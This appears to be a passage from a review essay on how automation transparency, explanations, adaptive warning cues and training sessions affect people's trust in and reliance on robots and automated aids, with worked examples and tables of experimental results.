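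Rajabiyazdi's collection has 46 experiments; 38 measured trust and 30 measured task performance. One analysis in Rajabiyazdi's *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* pooled ten studies and did not establish that transparency improves task performance on average. Ten studies with varied results can easily miss a real benefit, so transparency may still improve performance.

### What an average hides

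Suppose people with no display accept 80% of right advice and 40% of wrong advice. Display A raises both figures by ten percentage points. Display B raises the first to 90% but cuts the second to 30%. If people who reject wrong advice always choose correctly, the displays add this many correct decisions per 100:

| Share of advice that is right | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | +8 | +10 |
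| 75% | +5 | +10 |
| 50% | 0 | +10 |

Display A makes people accept more advice, whether right or wrong, while display B helps them judge which advice to accept. Yet a review of experiments with 90% reliable aids would find the two displays almost equally good. Display A's average benefit also depends on how often the experimenters made the aid fail, even though the display affects people the same way each time. Reviewers could avoid both problems by pooling acceptance rates for right and wrong advice separately.

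A reviewer can miss just as much by comparing only the simplest and fullest displays. In RoboLeader's first experiment, comparing operators who saw no reason with those who saw both the reason and the report's age would show a small benefit, but not the large one from showing the reason alone.

*The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023) varied how much information an automated aid showed and how risky each decision was. People checked the aid more on high-risk missions and rejected more of its wrong advice. Greater transparency led them to check it less and removed the extra time they had spent on risky decisions, but it didn't make their decisions more accurate. The researchers count this apparent gain in efficiency as a benefit. It is one if the display had already answered people's questions, but less checking could be dangerous if the aid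 later developed a fault that the display didn't show.

### Trust from a record and trust from a display

People who trust a robot equally can use it differently depending on why they trust it. *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust* (Eloy, Doherty and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment by Hussein and co-workers (2020) with a simulated swarm of drones. Trust based on the swarm's reliability made people rely on it more and reject its recommendations less often. Trust based on transparency led people to make more correct rejections, which improved performance.

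For example, one operator may trust a swarm because it has been right 50 times in a row, and another because they can see what the drones have detected. Both might rate their trust at six out of seven on a questionnaire. If the drones then mistake a shadow for a vehicle, only the second operator can check what they detected. This would explain why trust scores predict so little about who will catch a mistake.

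The experiment can't show that trust caused the difference, because experimenters can change a swarm's reliability or its display but not people's trust directly. A display might raise trust and also help people spot errors, without either effect causing the other. It may also be reasonable for people to reject less advice from a more reliable swarm, because less of it is wrong.

Other experiments have produced conflicting results on whether transparency affects trust. Eloy's team had 19 pairs of students work with a software agent to place crime-prevention resources on a map of Denver, and both the agent's reliability and its transparency affected trust. In the 2023 experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, people trusted the reliable aid more than the unreliable one (averages of 3.14 and 2.30), but seeing the aid's calculations did not significantly change their trust in either.

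### Do people read explanations only as a sign of competence?

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* argues against using explanations to calibrate trust. Its main evidence is the 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, but it also cites studies in which explanations from language models made people rely more on wrong answers as well as right ones.

In another study it cites, 457 clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure, and a biased AI that explained its advice lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. This figure combines the effects of the biased advice and the explanations. It shows that the explanations did little to protect clinicians from the biased advice, but not that the explanations themselves lowered accuracy.

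Mercado's displays and the scout robot's confidence figures helped people reject wrong advice, which wouldn't have happened if people took every display only as a sign of competence. The critique fits better with the six experiments Tatasciore's team pooled, where fuller displays raised trust and agreement but not the rejection of wrong advice. Even there, people became better overall at telling right advice from wrong, which a general impression of competence can't explain.

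The critique also includes evidence against its own claim. It reports that detailed explanations sometimes lower trust because they alert people to a system's limitations. People can react this way only if they take in the content of an explanation.

It also covers less than robot transparency as a whole, since it concerns only explanations produced after the fact for complex AI. A second, simpler program often produces these explanations, and they may not match what the AI computed. This objection doesn't apply to the scout robot's confidence figures, which came from the same calculation as its verdicts. It would apply if a neural network controlled a robot and a separate program explained the robot's decisions.

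Studies of on-screen advice give the critique some support. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which AI assistance improved people's performance, but adding explanations to the AI's predictions did not improve it further. It also cites research suggesting that reliance depends more on whether people can check a claim for themselves. RoboLeader's operators could do this in the first experiment but not the second, and reasons helped them only in the first.

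The content of explanations also mattered in *AI, Take the Wheel*, where explanations that referred to specific evidence in a question increased appropriate switching between a person's answer and the AI's by 12%. So the critique is right that an explanation doesn't calibrate trust just by being there, but its conclusion that explanations can't calibrate trust is wrong.

### Overtrust that grows while nothing goes wrong

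Most of these experiments lasted a single session. Pagliarani and colleagues argue that such studies miss the most important case, a person who has come to overtrust a robot after many routine handovers. The robot's hardware may wear out while the person's confidence grows. An owner can also undertrust a robot whose software has improved if they still judge it by their first impression.

Even a careful observer can make this mistake. Suppose a robot has handed over 300 cups without dropping one. An observer who started with no knowledge of the robot and assumes its reliability never changes would estimate its chance of success at 301/302, or 99.7%. The robot's grip then wears, and it starts to drop one cup in 20. After 20 more handovers, including one drop, the observer still estimates 99.4%. That is about one failure in 160 handovers, when the true rate is eight times as high.

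A new user who saw only the last 20 handovers would estimate 91%, which is too low. An experiment with new users could therefore find that they undertrust the same robot its long-term owner overtrusts.

A display of grip strength might reveal the wear, but only if the owner still looked at it after hundreds of uneventful handovers. Gegoff's participants may have stopped checking a 90% reliable aid within 120 missions. A long session can therefore reproduce some of the problem, but not months of wear or the loss of novelty that Pagliarani and colleagues say takes weeks. They present an argument, not a new experiment, and recommend that researchers follow people over repeated use and count how often those people step in.

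### Cues that appear when reliance looks misplaced

If people stop reading a display, a robot could warn them only when they seem to need it. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, tested this with a simulated drone that looked for potholes. At each checkpoint, people could let the drone inspect the road or examine a photograph of it themselves. The drone was right 90% of the time in good weather, but a thunderstorm after the sixth checkpoint cut its accuracy to 50%. An indicator on the screen always showed the drone's current reliability.

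The software assumed that people inspected better than the drone in bad weather and worse in good weather. It detected overtrust if a person chose the drone in bad weather and had already done so at at least one of the previous two checkpoints. It then gave one of four cues: a red warning sign, a falling tone, a drone with cartoon eyes, or the words "This choice might not be a good idea". A fifth group received no cue. The table covers the six checkpoints before the storm and the last six during it.

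| Cue | Inspected by the person, good weather | Inspected by the person, bad weather | Correct inspections, bad weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Warning sign | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Written warning | 17% | 63% | 72% |
| Cartoon eyes | 20% | 37% | 62% |

Without a cue, people did not significantly change how often they used the drone, even though they could hear the storm and see the indicator drop. Every group with a cue took over significantly more inspections after the weather changed. The written warning worked best, perhaps because it was the only cue that told people to reconsider their choice.

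Inspection accuracy did not differ significantly in the statistical sense, but the differences were about as large as we would expect from the change in behaviour. People were right in about 88% of their own inspections in bad weather. If they did 22% of the inspections and left the rest to a drone that was right half the time, about 58% would be correct. If they did 63%, about 74% would be correct. Okamura and Yamada also report a higher d′ with the written warning than with no cue (0.92 against 0.38), but their d′ measures how well the person and drone together detected potholes, not how well people told the drone's right answers from its wrong ones.

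The cues led people to rely on the drone less when it became less reliable, which is one part of calibration. But the storm never cleared, so the experiment didn't test whether people would go back to using the drone once it recovered. If they didn't, the cues would have replaced misuse with disuse. The results also exclude 78 of the 194 participants because they steered off the route and ran out of time.

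A cue like this also works only if the robot can detect when it has become worse than the person. The drone's software could do this because the experimenters had set its reliability, but the scout robot with the broken camera could not have given such a warning.

A later experiment, reported in *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), had a less encouraging result. Participants accepted or rejected advice about simulated unmanned vehicles. When their trust was inappropriate, some received a message telling them to take their time and check the display carefully. The message did not make their use of the advice more accurate, but a more transparent display did. Okamura and Yamada's participants could follow the warning by pressing another button, while those in the 2025 experiment still had to find the error themselves.

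Researchers are also trying to detect trust before people act. Eloy's team measured blood oxygen in the brain with infrared sensors on the head. They found it feasible to use readings from the 15 seconds before a decision to predict whether a person would trust the agent. A system using such sensors would still need a way to check whether the advice was correct, because the person may be right to trust it.

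### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another remedy is to make people think before the machine can influence them. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues tested three ways of doing this with 199 people who judged pictures of meals on a screen. Some had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's, some had to wait for its answer, and some saw it only if they asked. With these procedures, people accepted wrong advice less often than when they saw a recommendation and explanation straight away.

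*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* quotes the finding that, when the AI was wrong, people did best with the procedures they liked and trusted least. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

Deciding first could increase disuse if people become attached to their own answers. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time and a robot 80%, their errors are unrelated, and there are only two options. In 100 decisions, they will disagree 44 times, and the robot will be right in 32 of those. A person who always defers to the robot will make 80 correct decisions, compared with 70 for someone who keeps their own answer in a random half of the disagreements.

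This experiment did not involve robots, and the procedure suits only some robot tasks. A ship's officer with several minutes to spare could choose a manoeuvre before seeing the ship's plan. A person fleeing a fire has no time to do this, and the scout robot's teammate could only guess.

### First sessions that show a robot's limits

Pagliarani and colleagues point out that drivers now learn a partly automated car's limits by watching it fail during their first few trips. As an alternative, they propose but have not tested structured first sessions in which people experience a robot's limits before using it unsupervised.

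Ordinary practice may not reveal those limits. If a robot fails in 5% of attempts, about 36% of people will see no failures in their first 20. A trainer could stage failures, for example by asking the robot to pick up a wet glass or work in a dark room. But someone who sees five staged failures in 20 attempts may conclude that the robot succeeds only 75% of the time. The trainer would need to explain how rare those conditions are in normal use, especially since Desai and colleagues found that early failures damage trust.

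Some evidence suggests that teaching people about a system beforehand can help more than showing them messages while they work. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, a 2025 experiment, instructions about simple features of an automated aid's algorithm substantially improved the joint performance of people and the aid, but a valid confidence measure for each decision did not. Ventura and colleagues warned lay users about small image distortions in 2026, and this had a weaker effect.

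Neither experiment used a robot, and in both, people learned about the system from a description rather than by watching it fail. To test the proposal with robots, researchers could show one group staged failures, give a second a written list of the same limits, and give a third ordinary practice. Weeks later, they could have the robot fail in conditions people had met and in new ones. People would need another session whenever a software update changed the robot's limits.
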